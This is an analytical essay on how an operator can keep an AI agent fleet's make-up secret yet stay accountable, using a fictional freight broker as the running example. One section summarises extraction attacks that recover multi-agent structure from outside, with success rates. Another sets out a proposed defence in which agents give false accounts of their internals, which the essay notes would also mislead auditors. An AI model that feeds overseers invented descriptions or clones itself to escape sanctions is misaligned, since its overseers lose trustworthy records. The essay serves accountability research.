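# Withholding the make-up of an AI agent fleet while keeping its operator accountable

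## What is an AI agent fleet, and what does it mean to disclose only part of its composition?

An AI agent is a language model that can use software tools to take actions, such as searching a database, sending an email, changing a file or paying a bill. Companies increasingly run many agents at once. Details of which agents a company runs, which models they use and what they have the power to do can be trade secrets, and can also help an attacker choose a target. But a defrauded customer, a court or a regulator may need some of the same facts to find out who did what. The question is how far a company can keep those facts private and still be accountable for what its agents do. This question does not yet seem to have its own literature. Most of the evidence comes from neighbouring work on digital identity, auditing, cryptography and arms control, and those results may not apply to agents.

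An *instance* is one running copy of an agent, with its own task, context (the text it has in view) and permissions. A *fleet* is all the instances that one organisation runs for a purpose during a stated period. The *operator* is that organisation, and it is accountable for the fleet. *Counterparties* are the outside people, firms and services that deal with an instance. The *harness* is the software around the model. It assigns tasks, tools and memory, and coordinates the instances.

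Papers on the subject define an instance slightly differently. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifiers for single instances and ties each one to a context window and an initial user, so an instance is roughly a chat session. Under this definition, even regenerating an answer in a chat creates a new instance. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes between the trained model, the configured agent (a model plus a prompt, a persona and a set of tools) and the running process, and notes that one configuration may run as thousands of processes at the same time. A firm could therefore truthfully say that it has three agents, twelve or a thousand, depending on whether it counts models, configurations or instances.

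### How one request becomes many instances

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a feature called dynamic workflows. The user types a request, the Claude model writes a short program for it, and a runtime executes that program in the background, starting subagents (instances that work on parts of a larger task). Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* includes a sample program that searches a web application for missing login checks. It starts one subagent to list the relevant files and then another for each file on the list. If the list has 400 files, the program starts 401 subagents, a number the user did not specify.

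The runtime allows up to 1,000 agents per run and, by default, at most 16 working at once. Most runs are presumably far smaller, since Claude's default guideline is to aim for fewer than ten agents. Moonshot AI advertises a similar scale for its *Agent Swarm*, with up to 300 subagents working in parallel and over 4,000 tool calls per task.

These limits show why a fleet must be defined over a stated period. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models organise such swarms, uses $H_t$ for the set of subagents running at step $t$ and $\rho_t = |H_t|$ for their number. A workflow that uses its full allowance employs 1,000 instances over the run, but $\rho_t$ never exceeds 16 on the default setting, so an inspector who counted at one moment would miss more than 98 per cent of them.

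The membership does not exist in advance either. In the scheme of Gao and colleagues, a coordinating agent creates each subagent during the work and gives it a configuration

$$\phi_i = (r_i, m_i, \tau_i, c_i),$$

where $r_i$ is its role, $m_i$ the model it runs on, $\tau_i$ the tools it may use and $c_i$ its local context. Even after that, the configuration can change. In the research system that *ArcticSwarm* (2026) describes, the harness swaps a subagent's role, tools and instructions at every new assignment, so that "browsing agent" and "reviewer" are two states of one process.

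The plan for a run also doesn't reliably record what ran. A Claude Code workflow may name a model for a stage, but if the user's organisation has blocked that model, the software substitutes another. A stalled subagent restarts from the same prompt up to five times, without the transcript of its first attempt. If every instance is defined as having its own context, each attempt is a separate instance, even though the program specified only one.

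### What composition covers

*Composition* means the facts about a fleet's members. The example throughout is a fictional freight broker, a firm that finds lorries for companies with goods to move. Its list for a stated period has 1,000 agent instances, of which 700 run on model A, 250 on model B and 50 on model C. Sixty of the 1,000 are allowed to make payments.

Those figures give the number of instances, the split by model and one permission. A fuller record would also give the version of each model, because two versions with the same name may behave differently. It would list which instances quote prices, which book lorries and which chase delivery papers. Permissions need more detail than a yes or no, since an instance that may pay a carrier £200 differs a good deal from one that may pay anybody any sum.

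The connections between instances also matter, especially the record of which instance started which. Chan and colleagues imagine a user who tells one instance to run an influence campaign. That instance creates many descendants, each of which works on a single person. Someone who finds one descendant can trace it back to the source only if its identifier is linked to its ancestor's. The last element is the people the fleet serves. The broker's instances carry customers' names, prices and routes in their contexts, so a complete description of the fleet would also describe the broker's clients.

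Totals like these leave much of the fleet's composition undisclosed, but a reader can still infer some of it. For example, the broker has not revealed which models its payment agents use. But 60 instances are allowed to make payments and only 50 instances run on model C, so at least ten of the payment agents must run on A or B.

### Disclosed to whom?

A fact about a fleet is never simply "disclosed". Somebody receives it, and different recipients have different uses for it. Chan and colleagues distinguish primary parties, who receive an instance's identifier because they are dealing with it (a service, a user, another instance), from secondary parties such as auditors and regulators, who get it later from records or from somebody else. For the broker, the likely recipients and their questions are these:

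| Recipient | What it might ask |
|---|---|
| A counterparty, such as a haulier | Does this agent work for you, and may it agree a price? |
| The public, rivals included | How many agents do you run, and on whose models? |
| An auditor, who checks claims without taking the operator's word | Is your list true, and is anything missing from it? |
| A regulator | Do the instances that handle money follow the rules on payments? |
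| An investigator, after a loss | Which instance sent this payment, and what started it? |

*Selective disclosure* means revealing chosen facts from a larger record, with proof that they belong to it, and withholding the rest. For example, an instance's instructions may contain both a customer's private details and a jailbreak, which is text that defeats the model's safeguards. The haulier has an interest in knowing about the jailbreak, but not the private details. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026), written by staff at the bodies behind a Chinese national identity system for agents, describes a similar idea as separating association from disclosure. An authority can bind an agent to a verified person or firm without revealing which one to anyone who trades with the agent.

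Chan and colleagues concede that a recipient can pass on what it has learned, on purpose or by accident, and that a data breach can make a confidential record public. Information that an operator gives its auditor therefore stays confidential only as long as the auditor keeps it safe.

A rival wants the broker's whole list. A customer who lost money to one of the payment agents needs only one line of it, and an auditor may not care about any particular line but has to know that the list is complete. Publishing the list would satisfy the customer and the auditor but also give the rival what it wants, while keeping it secret would leave the customer and the auditor with only the broker's word.

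### The three parts of accountability

*Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) points to substantial evidence that the disciplines that use the word "accountability" share no definition of it. A narrow definition from public administration is the most useful for fleets because one can check whether an arrangement meets it. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), which is about the European Union, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

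Two features of this definition matter for fleets. Openness alone does not satisfy it, because a company can publish a great deal that no particular body has to examine. Sanctions must also be possible, though the forum need not impose any; otherwise the actor is only providing information. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies much the same test to AI and finds that too many current systems fail it. *No One to Blame* (2026) draws on later work that allows for several actors, including developers and users, and several forums at once.

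The forum must first know whom to summon. Bovens discusses this difficulty as "the problem of many hands", in which outsiders often struggle to determine who contributed to an organisation's conduct and whom they can call to account for it. In a fleet, AI instances as well as people may have contributed to an act, so accountability here has three parts: tracing the act to a responsible party, obtaining an explanation, and imposing a remedy.

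He and colleagues argue that tracing takes two links, one from the action to the agent and one from the agent to a legal person. Without the second link, someone who observes an agent in perfect detail still has nobody to sue. The second link can also mislead, because the legal person it identifies may be a front man and not the one responsible. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) use "thin" identity for the tie between an AI's actions and a human principal, and "thick" identity for telling AI agents apart. They illustrate the problem with an invented case set in 2030. A householder taps "Yes" to a faster internet connection, and one agent spawns seventeen copies of itself, which bring in other companies' models. Three months later the FBI comes to the house about unauthorised use of a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims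 the one that approved the connection.

The operator has to provide an explanation. If one of the broker's instances sent a customer's money to a thief, the customer or a court will want to know what the broker had told that instance to do, why it could make payments, and whether anyone was monitoring it. Some of the answers lie in the fleet's composition, and others in logs of what happened or in decisions the broker's staff made.

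The remedy might be a refund, a fine or an order to withdraw permissions, but it would achieve little if it applied only to the agent instance. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that a sanctioned agent could clone itself and acquire new credentials, much as the owners of an indebted firm close it and reopen under a new name. It suggests requiring agents to be backed by registered capital or insurance. When a fleet's operator is known, it is simpler to make the operator pay.

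### Four tools for proving part of a record

The broker needs a way to show the customer one line and prove that it comes from the real list, while keeping the other 999 lines hidden. Proposals for doing this rely on four cryptographic tools.

A *hash* is a short string that a function computes from a file of any size. *AuthPDB* (2018), a paper on checking answers from outsourced databases, gives the function's two important properties. It is one-way, so nobody can feasibly recover the file from the string, and collision-resistant, so nobody can feasibly find two files with the same string.

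A *digital signature* is a value that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message and that anyone with the matching public key can check. It shows who issued the message and that nobody has altered it since. Chan and colleagues suggest signing each instance's identifier so that an impostor cannot issue one in someone else's name.

A *commitment* is a short value, published in advance, that doesn't reveal a record but makes any later change to it detectable. In *Authenticated Private Set Intersection* (2025), each party commits to a whole dataset by hashing the entries and then hashing the hashes together until a single value remains, the Merkle root. Each entry in a fleet list also needs a secret random number, because a rival who saw some of the hashes could otherwise hash likely entries and look for a match.

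A *zero-knowledge proof* proves that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The broker could in principle use one to convince an auditor that exactly 60 entries on its committed list carry permission to pay, without showing any of the entries.

### Correctness and completeness

All of these tools work on the list as the broker wrote it. Suppose an engineer starts one more payment agent and never adds it to the list. The 1,000 lines are still true, the hashes still match and the signature is still valid. If the unlisted agent defrauds a customer, that customer can't ask for the agent's line because the list doesn't have one.

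*Correctness* means that everything on a declared list is truly described, and *completeness* means that nothing that belongs on the list was left off. The terms come from nuclear arms control, where inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check states' declarations of their nuclear material. The agency's inspections began with correctness, according to an article in the IAEA's bulletin. In 1991 the agency uncovered a covert weapons programme in Iraq. In 1995 its governing board reaffirmed that safeguards agreements should serve to verify both properties, according to a chronology from the US Department of Energy (2021). The IAEA (2013) describes checking both as its right and its obligation, and says it must give credible assurance that no state is diverting declared material and that no undeclared material or activity exists.

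The distinction applies easily to agent fleets, but the means of checking may not. Nuclear material is physical, and making it takes plants that inspectors can visit. A short program can start an agent instance in seconds on rented computers in another country, and the instance may be gone within the hour. Even for nuclear material, the bulletin article holds that nobody can deal effectively with the completeness problem without a high level of co-operation from the inspected state. An auditor of the broker's fleet probably depends even more on the broker's co-operation, unless a party outside the broker's control keeps its own record of what the agents do.

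## What can rivals and attackers learn from a fleet's composition?

An operator may have good reasons to withhold its list of agents. Much of a fleet's value is in how the firm has arranged it. *IP Leakage Attacks Targeting LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which badly structured groups of agents did worse than a single agent. A rival who learned the arrangement could copy it without repeating the trial and error behind it. *Agent Harness Distillation* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of a harness as a search through many possible roles, tools and plans, which developers continue as the underlying models change.

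The roles can also reveal strategy. Wang and colleagues give the example of a financial advice system with five agents. A competitor can tell from the number of agents how finely the developer has divided the work, and from their connections which analyses feed which decisions and where the bottlenecks are. If ten of the freight broker's instances were assigned to find return loads from Rotterdam, a rival could guess where the broker plans to grow.

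Neither paper deals with the choice of suppliers or with capacity, but information about either would be commercially valuable. The broker's split between models A, B and C shows how much it depends on each supplier, which would help a rival estimate the broker's costs and help the maker of model A negotiate prices. If a rival could track the number of instances that book lorries from month to month, it would have a rough measure of the broker's sales.

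### What an attacker could use

A thief would look for other things in the same list, such as the model version, because an attack that works on one model may fail on another. When Cui and colleagues tried the same extraction attack on five models, it recovered an average share of the hidden structure that ranged from 34 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 95 per cent for Kimi-K2.6. Someone who knew which model the broker's payment agents ran on could prepare an attack for it and test it privately first.

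Permissions matter more, because a thief with the broker's list could go straight to the sixty instances that can make payments and ignore the other 940. If those sixty were hard to reach directly, knowing the connections between instances would help. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how one compromised subagent can spread malicious instructions through a whole system because the agents trust each other's messages. The thief might therefore start with a poorly guarded instance that reads delivery papers and passes its results to one that pays hauliers.

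Security researchers call a system a black box when an attacker sees only its inputs and outputs, and a white box when the attacker can also see its workings. Many published attacks on groups of agents assume that the attacker already knows their tools and settings. Wang and colleagues argue that extracting these facts first makes a black-box system "effectively white-box", so those attacks can be used. Cui and colleagues likewise expect attacks to take less effort and be better aimed once the attacker knows how the agents are connected. This is plausible, but neither group measured how much effort it saves, and Wang and colleagues leave the follow-on attacks to later work.

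The broker's customers have an interest in secrecy too. Even a list of roles without customers' names could help identify one, since a sudden rise in instances that arrange refrigerated transport from one small port might point to a single importer. Cui and colleagues also suggest a risk similar to "membership inference" attacks, which test whether a particular record was in a model's training data. An attack on an agent system would test whether a particular pattern of work was part of its handling of a given request. They don't demonstrate such an attack, so for now the privacy case depends more on reasoning than on measurement.

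### Can outsiders work out the structure anyway?

Withholding the list protects these facts only if outsiders can't discover them another way. Wang and colleagues tested this with an attack called MASLEAK. The attacker knows only the system's general purpose and, like any customer, can send messages to the first agent and read the final answer. The researchers generated 810 systems for work in software, finance and medicine, and ran them on four models. Each system had three to six agents in one of five layouts, such as a line, a star or a tree.

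Their headline result is an average success rate of 87 per cent for prompts and task instructions and 92 per cent for system architecture. The detailed scores, on which 1 is perfect, are more mixed:

| What the attacker tried to recover | Generated systems (range of averages for four models) | Ten CrewAI systems | Ten Coze systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | 0.94–0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
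| Connections between agents | 0.87–0.90 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Standing instructions, similar in meaning | 0.72–0.85 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Standing instructions, exact text | 0.52–0.72 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Tools | 0.35–0.71 | 0.54 | 0.59 |

The 87 per cent is close to the average of two similarity scores for GPT-4o, the most vulnerable of the four models. A similarity score of 0.87 means that the recovered text was close in meaning to the original, not that 87 per cent of attempts succeeded. But the attack did very well on every model at recovering the number of agents and their connections. It typically needed fewer than ten queries and nearly always took less than 11 seconds.

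The twenty systems that Wang and colleagues present as real-world tests were built on CrewAI and Coze, two platforms for multi-agent systems. They are realistic, but none was a company's live fleet. The CrewAI systems were public examples that the researchers ran on their own machines, and PhD students built the Coze systems for the study. The models are also old by now. Recovery declined as the number of agents rose from three to six, partly because information from an agent in the middle has to pass intact through every later step to reach the final answer. It is an open question whether the attack would recover much from a fleet of 1,000.

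### Systems that form their structure at run time

All of those systems had a fixed structure, so every query met the same agents. In a system like Claude Code the set of agents depends on the request, and OpenAI now offers developers a similar feature. Cui and colleagues asked whether outsiders could still recover the structure. They describe the problem as

$$h_x = \mathcal{I}_{\mathcal{H}}(x), \qquad y = \mathrm{Exec}(\theta, h_x, x).$$

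Here $x$ is the user's request and $\mathcal{H}$ is the permanent harness. The function $\mathcal{I}_{\mathcal{H}}$ builds $h_x$, the temporary arrangement of agents, tools and memory for that request. The model $\theta$ works within $h_x$ to produce the answer $y$. The system discards $h_x$ after the run, and the attacker sees only $y$.

The researchers tested three agent programs, Claude Code, Oh-My-Pi and Hermes, each with one model from OpenAI and one from DeepSeek. They used the systems' logs, which the attacker could not read, to check how much of each extracted description was true. They made four comparisons, and the averages below cover all six combinations. The first and last rows follow from the omission and contradiction rates the paper reports.

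| Comparison | Agreement | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer, with no attack, against the ordinary run | 37% | 42% |
| Extracted description against the run under attack | 83% | 48% |
| Extracted description against the ordinary run | 48% | 32% |
| Run under attack against the ordinary run | 44% | 42% |

An attacker could get a mostly accurate description of a run, but the attack changed the run. Cui and colleagues say the structure under attack stayed "substantially consistent" with the ordinary one, which is hard to reconcile with agreement of 44 per cent. The 48 per cent in the third row is probably the better guide to what a rival would learn about the system's normal work.

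The extracted descriptions were enough to make a good copy. The researchers had a programming agent build a new harness from them and refine it over several rounds, which took about three and a half hours per system. With the same underlying model, the copy came within 2.2 per cent of the original's performance, although only 54 per cent of its structure matched. Simpler copies, made before the refinement, raised three other models' scores on mathematics and computer science tests by an average of 6.7 per cent, though some made no difference and a few lowered the scores.

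Cui and colleagues explain why a copy may work without being exact. Two different harnesses can give the same answers to every request, and an outsider who sees only the answers can't tell which one is in use. That might not matter to a rival of the broker, which wants a fleet that finds lorries equally well, but it would matter a great deal to a thief who needs to know which instance can pay £50,000. Withholding the list may therefore protect the broker better against theft than against imitation.

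The attacker in these tests also had advantages that most outsiders lack. He could install the agent program on his own machine and choose the model it ran on, whereas a haulier writing to the broker's agents can do neither.

### A defence that gives false answers

The last column of the table shows the effect of a defence that Cui and colleagues propose, a standing instruction to treat any request about the agent's internal structure or workflow as attempted theft. The agent must respond with a plausible but false description while still doing the user's task properly. The instruction cut the accuracy of the extracted descriptions from 83 to 48 per cent and raised the share of details that contradicted the truth from 12 to 44 per cent. Accuracy on the users' tasks hardly changed.

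The defence's effect depended heavily on the system. With the DeepSeek model, it reduced recovery from 74 to 28 per cent for Oh-My-Pi, but only from 94 to 78 per cent for Hermes. In the separate test on five models, the researchers put harness descriptions directly into each model's context. There, the defence reduced the average leak from 58 to 32 per cent on GPT-5.6 and from 93 to 92 per cent on DeepSeek-V4. Cui and colleagues call their results a conservative estimate because they tried only one fixed instruction in a single round of questions, and a more adaptive defence might do better. An attacker who knew about the false answers could also adapt, but the researchers didn't test this.

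A larger problem is that the instruction applies to *any* request about the structure. If the broker used it, an auditor who asked a payment agent which other instances could approve its transfers would get the same kind of invented answer as a thief. So would a customer who asked whether a person had checked a payment. Cui and colleagues suggest that users could use the extraction method to audit a system when they can't see its logs, but their defence would stop such audits from working.

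An open refusal would let the auditor know that something was missing, but it may protect less than a false answer. When Wang and colleagues told their agents to refuse such requests, the overall extraction score fell only from 0.74 to 0.70. An operator that uses false answers should tell its auditor about them and provide the true records by another route. Cui and colleagues suggest proving chosen security properties with zero-knowledge proofs, though they concede that some information would still leak.

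### When the supplier hides part of the fleet from its operator

Some withholding is not the operator's choice. Cui and colleagues mention that Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, encrypts the tasks that a main agent gives to its subagents. In *Regression*, a bug report to OpenAI, the GitHub user ignatremizov traces the encryption to a change of 5 June 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents*, a developer who opens the session history now finds an unreadable string instead of the task description. When the article appeared, the encryption was compulsory for the two larger GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, while the smallest, Luna, still left readable text.

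The French article *L'outil CLI de Codex d'OpenAI chiffre désormais les instructions* adds that only OpenAI can decrypt the messages. It lists three kinds of message: the task that starts a new subagent, later messages between agents, and follow-up tasks. The subagent still receives and carries out its instructions, so the encryption affects only what the user can read afterwards.

Cui and colleagues present the encryption as protection for the provider's intellectual property. It may well have that effect, but OpenAI had not given its reasons. The Decoder considers it plausible that OpenAI wants to stop competitors from training their models on the messages, or that it is extending a privacy measure that avoids storing plain text on its servers.

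Whatever the motive, the encryption can leave an operator unable to explain what its own fleet did. Suppose that the broker used Codex to maintain its booking software, and a subagent deleted a customer's orders. The local logs would show the deletion, but not whether the main agent had assigned the wrong task or the subagent had misunderstood a correct one, so the broker could not give the customer a full explanation. The bug report proposes keeping the encrypted message for the subagent and storing a readable copy in the user's own history. This would restore the audit trail, but if OpenAI's aim is to keep the text from competitors, a readable copy would defeat it. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* has a section on telemetry and audit trails, so the company does recognise the value of such records.

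### How much does withholding protect?

The experiments suggest that a small system can't reliably hide how many agents it has or how they are connected from a determined outsider who can send it messages. If attackers can learn these facts in ten queries, an operator has a weak argument for withholding them from an auditor to keep them from attackers.

Other facts are probably safer. Tools were the hardest item for MASLEAK to recover on three of the four models, and neither attack tried to find out which model each agent ran on or the limits of its permissions. Neither method could reach instances that have no connection to a public-facing agent. The broker therefore has the strongest case for withholding the details of its sixty payment agents and the weakest for withholding the size of its fleet, although published totals can reveal more together than separately.

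Withholding a fleet's make-up may also obstruct honest outsiders more than dishonest ones. A thief can work from a half-wrong description by trying an attack many times. A customer who has lost money needs a reliable answer, and an account coaxed out of the agent itself would be poor evidence in court.

### Secrecy as a way to avoid scrutiny

An operator may also cite these dangers to avoid scrutiny. In *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) make this argument about algorithms that help decide things like who gets a loan, a job or a school place. In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when one party acts on behalf of another but has interests of its own. The "agent" in their article is a company or public body, not an AI, and the principal is the public.

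Organizations usually defend secrecy by arguing that people would game the system or that competitors would copy it. New York City school officials, for example, have used both arguments to justify keeping parts of the admissions lottery secret. Cofone and Strandburg accept that such arguments may be sincere. But secrecy may also hide a biased or careless system, and an outsider can't tell which is the case from the argument alone. They conclude that claims for secrecy should be open to rebuttal.

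They also think each claim holds in fewer cases than the people who make it suggest. People can game an algorithm, for instance, only if they can change the features it measures, the change is worthwhile, and it improves their score without making them more deserving. Trade secrecy benefits society only where a developer could not otherwise recover its investment, and a head start, a patent or a contract that already pays for the development may be enough. On this reasoning, a government department that paid a firm to build it a custom fleet would have little ground for calling the design a trade secret. The broker has a better claim, because it paid for its own fleet and competes with firms that could copy it.

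Some harms of disclosure are real, and Cofone and Strandburg don't deny it. If a few hours' work produces a copy of a harness that nearly matches the original, that is good evidence that the harness is worth protecting. The operator still has to show that giving the particular fact to the particular person asking for it would cause harm. The broker could easily show this for a public list of its payment agents and their limits, but would struggle to show it for an auditor who wanted to know how many such agents there were and had agreed to keep the answer confidential.

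Cofone and Strandburg want disclosure to vary with the audience for this reason. A company might publish its error rates, which reveal little about its methods, and show its code only to a regulator. If the error rates looked suspicious, the company would have to explain itself and perhaps disclose more. The broker's closest equivalent might be the share of its agents' payments that customers dispute. If that share were three times the industry average, a regulator would have grounds to ask what the payment agents are permitted to do, and the broker would have to give a specific reason for refusing to answer.

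This part of their proposal may be harder to apply to fleets. A lending algorithm makes the same kind of decision thousands of times, so its errors are fairly easy to count and compare. The broker's instances do many different jobs, and a low rate of disputes could mean that the fleet works well or that customers have not noticed its errors.

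## When does accountability depend on knowing which instances were in the fleet?

A haulier that has lost money to one of the freight broker's agents mostly wants its money back. If the broker admits that the agent was its own and pays, the haulier has little reason to care whether the fleet had ten instances or 1,000. But a regulator that has just learned of a dangerous fault in model B needs to know which instances to stop, and the broker's name isn't enough to identify them. One proposal for identifying AI agents focuses on making a registered owner answer for everything its agents do, while another focuses on giving each instance its own identifier.

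### One owner for the whole fleet

Arbel and colleagues compare thin identity, the tie between an AI's action and a human principal, to the rules that require banks to identify their customers. They expect people to resist it. Anyone who might be liable for an agent would prefer that nobody could trace it, and starting a new instance is far easier than forging a human identity.

They also think thin identity is not enough. Suppose a shop's employee kills someone for reasons of his own. If the law could make the shop pay but could not punish the employee, the one person who could easily have prevented the crime would have no legal reason to hold back. They argue that capable AI agents will be in a similar position, because no operator can foresee or watch every decision an agent makes. The law should therefore be able to penalise the AI itself by taking away money or computing power it needs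 for its goals.

To deter AIs by punishing them, the law needs thick identity, which sorts AIs by the goals they pursue. Arbel and colleagues illustrate it with twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna for Betty's crimes deters nobody. But if both twins are content whenever either one gets her way, the law has to punish both. By this test, a thousand instances might be a single agent if they share the same goals, and two copies of the same model might be two agents if they have different tasks.

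Nobody can reliably read an AI's goals from outside, and a proposed legal form, the "algorithmic corporation" or *A-corp*, would make it unnecessary. An A-corp is a company that people own and AIs run. It can hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. A human owner registers it, and one AI receives a master key that lets it take any lawful action on the company's behalf. That AI can issue *tokens* to other instances. A token is a signed credential with limits on time, amount or type of action. For example, one instance may inspect network settings but not change them, and another may authorise purchases of up to $100.

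A bank that deals with one of these instances checks the signature on the token and whether the transaction falls within its limits. It doesn't need to know how many other instances there are, or whether the one it dealt with yesterday still exists.

Liability works in the same way. Anything an instance does with a valid token counts as the A-corp's own act, and the A-corp can't plead that a subagent exceeded its instructions, because the law does not recognise the subagent. The owner can lose the value of its stake. A court could make the owner pay more if the owner underfunded the A-corp, mixed the company's assets with its own or used the company to hide a fraud. An owner who ordered the wrongful act would have no protection. None of this involves counting instances. Arbel and colleagues claim that A-corps would organise themselves into units with coherent goals without any human knowing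 how many AIs they contained, or of what kind. An AI with the master key would give wide powers only to AIs that shared its aims, and A-corps that chose badly would run out of money.

The scheme still keeps a record of the fleet's inner structure. Every action carries a token's signature, so an investigator can follow the chain of delegation from that token to the master key and on to the owner. But the token doesn't show which model its holder ran on, only what the holder was allowed to do. If several copies use the same token, the investigator can't tell from the signature which one acted.

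A-corps also work better for transactions than for break-ins. In law, an A-corp acts only when it presents a valid credential, and an agent breaking into someone's network has no reason to present one. Arbel and colleagues accept that accident victims never get the chance to check a credential, and they think the law should eventually make registration compulsory. That would help with careless operators more than with criminals. The claim about self-organisation is an economic prediction, and no A-corp yet exists to test it. The broker needs only the simpler half of the proposal, since it is already a company that a customer can sue.

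The registry could optionally record each key's limits, for example that its holder may commit the A-corp to $10,000 in one market until a certain date. A haulier would then not have to take the agent's word for them, but this would weaken secrecy, because a thief could search the registry for the broker's sixty payment agents. A registry that returned only yes or no for a proposed transaction would reveal much less.

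### An identifier for every instance

The ID that Chan and colleagues propose has an identifier and a set of attributes. The identifier combines a part shared by every instance of a system, which changes when the underlying model changes, with a part unique to the instance. The attributes they tentatively suggest are a system card (the developer's description of the system and its test results), a database of past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that started this one or were started by it. An ID could also include a safety certificate, the instance's own incident history or, where the stakes are high, the user's identity. Services and other agents would receive the ID when they dealt with the instance, and auditors or regulators could get it afterwards.

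Chan and colleagues describe an agent that makes recommendations across many websites, malfunctions and starts flooding discussion forums with spam. Each forum can cancel the agent's access, but that doesn't stop it elsewhere. If every forum sees the same ID, they can all complain to the company that runs the agent, which can see that the complaints concern one instance and shut it down.

In another of Chan and colleagues' cases, a user's agent starts several subagents and has them make scam calls through a telephone service. The service stores each subagent's ID with the record of its calls. The police take the IDs to the companies that run the subagents, with a warrant if necessary, and follow the links back to the first agent and its user. Chan and colleagues expect only a modest benefit, because the police could probably trace the subagents' internet addresses instead, so IDs might only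 save time. The scammer could also choose a provider that issues no IDs, or run the agents himself.

Chan and colleagues also acknowledge that IDs could compromise privacy. Even if an ID doesn't name the user, the times and details of an instance's activities may be enough to identify them. Outsiders could track an ID across services, much as cookies track visitors across websites. A government could demand the provider's list matching IDs to users. Once IDs exist, there will be pressure to attach more information to them. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend only limited experiments, mainly where agents make large payments or contact people, and would still let instances without IDs use services.

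Their paper focuses more on users' privacy than on operators' secrets, but the same IDs would reveal a good deal about a fleet. A haulier that kept every ID it received over a month could count the instances it had dealt with and see which system each one used. A few hauliers that pooled their records could estimate the broker's split between models A, B and C. The broker could prevent this by showing each haulier a different identifier for the same instance. But then three hauliers with the same complaint would not know it was about the same agent, and only the broker could connect their reports.

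The two proposals differ more on who should see the records than on which records should exist. Both let an investigator trace an action back through the instances behind it. With an A-corp, the counterparty sees a permission, while with an instance ID it sees a particular agent with a history. Which is better depends on what someone needs to do.

### Compensating a victim

Suppose one of the broker's instances pays £8,000 of a customer's money to a thief who sent a false invoice. If the contract makes the broker liable whether or not it was careless, the customer only has to show that the payment came from the broker's fleet, which the customer could do with the A-corp's token.

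If the customer has to prove negligence, a court would need to know the broker's name, the instance's permissions and instructions, and any checks on its work. Arbel and colleagues agree that nobody can begin to assess negligence before identifying the AI that acted and the person who sent it. But these facts concern one instance and perhaps two or three connected to it.

The choice of model might matter later, if the broker blamed the model for the mistake and tried to recover the money from the model's supplier. If the broker was bankrupt, even a perfect record of the fleet wouldn't get the customer paid, but compulsory insurance might.

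### Withdrawing a faulty version

When the fault is in the software, accountability does depend on knowing which instances were in the fleet. Suppose one version of model B sometimes swaps two digits in a bank account number, and 180 of the broker's 250 model B instances ran that version. A regulator that knew only who owned the fleet could order the broker to stop all its agents, including 820 sound ones, or ask the broker to find the faulty ones and trust it to do so.

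Chan and colleagues compare instance IDs to the serial numbers that let a manufacturer recall a product, and the comparison fits here. An identifier that changes with the model would let the broker quickly pick out the 180 instances. It would also help with instances that had already finished, because somebody has to check the payments they made.

The record must show what ran, not just what was planned, because a tool such as Claude Code may replace a blocked model with another. Labels can also be out of date. Chan and colleagues point out that OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 by April 2024 without updating the system card it published with the first version.

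Even so, the regulator doesn't need a description of the 820 unaffected instances, but it does need to know that the list of 180 is complete, since a single forgotten payment agent could go on sending money to the wrong accounts. The broker also needs to tell customers whose payments passed through the faulty version, which it can do without publishing anything about its fleet.

### Stopping a repeat offender

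An instance is a poor target for a ban because the broker could replace it within seconds with another that has a new ID. The links to earlier instances are meant to help, but Chan and colleagues admit that a user can break them by copying the old instance's inputs into a new one by hand. Detecting this more reliably would mean comparing what different instances had been told, which Chan and colleagues consider too invasive for ordinary uses.

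If the broker itself has instructed its agents to overcharge, the regulator needs to recognise the broker when it comes back under another name. A registered owner helps with this. Arbel and colleagues answer the worry that owners would create a new A-corp for every instance by arguing that each one would cost money to register and fund. They add that AT&T has not set up millions of subsidiaries to talk to its customers. That is persuasive for a company with ordinary business, but a fraudster might recover the cost of a hundred registrations from one theft.

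Sometimes the fault lies in a configuration that several instances share. A badly written instruction, for example, might lead every payment agent that receives it to skip a check on new recipients. Banning the broker would then be excessive, and banning one instance would leave the others still skipping the check. It would be more useful to know which configuration the instance had and which other instances share it. The broker could show a regulator a hash of the configuration instead of its text, so that the regulator would notice if an identical one came back into use. This would catch a broker that carelessly reused the configuration, but not one trying to avoid detection, since changing one character produces a different hash.

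Arbel and colleagues would add a fourth possibility, in which the AI is pursuing goals of its own and only a penalty aimed at the AI will change its behaviour. They may be right about future systems, but for a fleet that books lorries, withdrawing the configuration and fining the company seem likely to correct most misbehaviour.

### Agents that look independent

Suppose a customer asks five freight agents for quotes and takes the cheapest. The agents have valid credentials and different names, but they all belong to one firm, which has decided in advance what the cheapest quote will be. Computer scientists call this a *Sybil attack*, in which one party runs many identities that seem separate. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* that swarms of cloned agents could use such attacks to control markets, escape bad reputations and commit fraud. They propose that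 an agent's identity combine a fingerprint of its model, a record of its behaviour, a cryptographic key and a link to the person who delegated authority to it.

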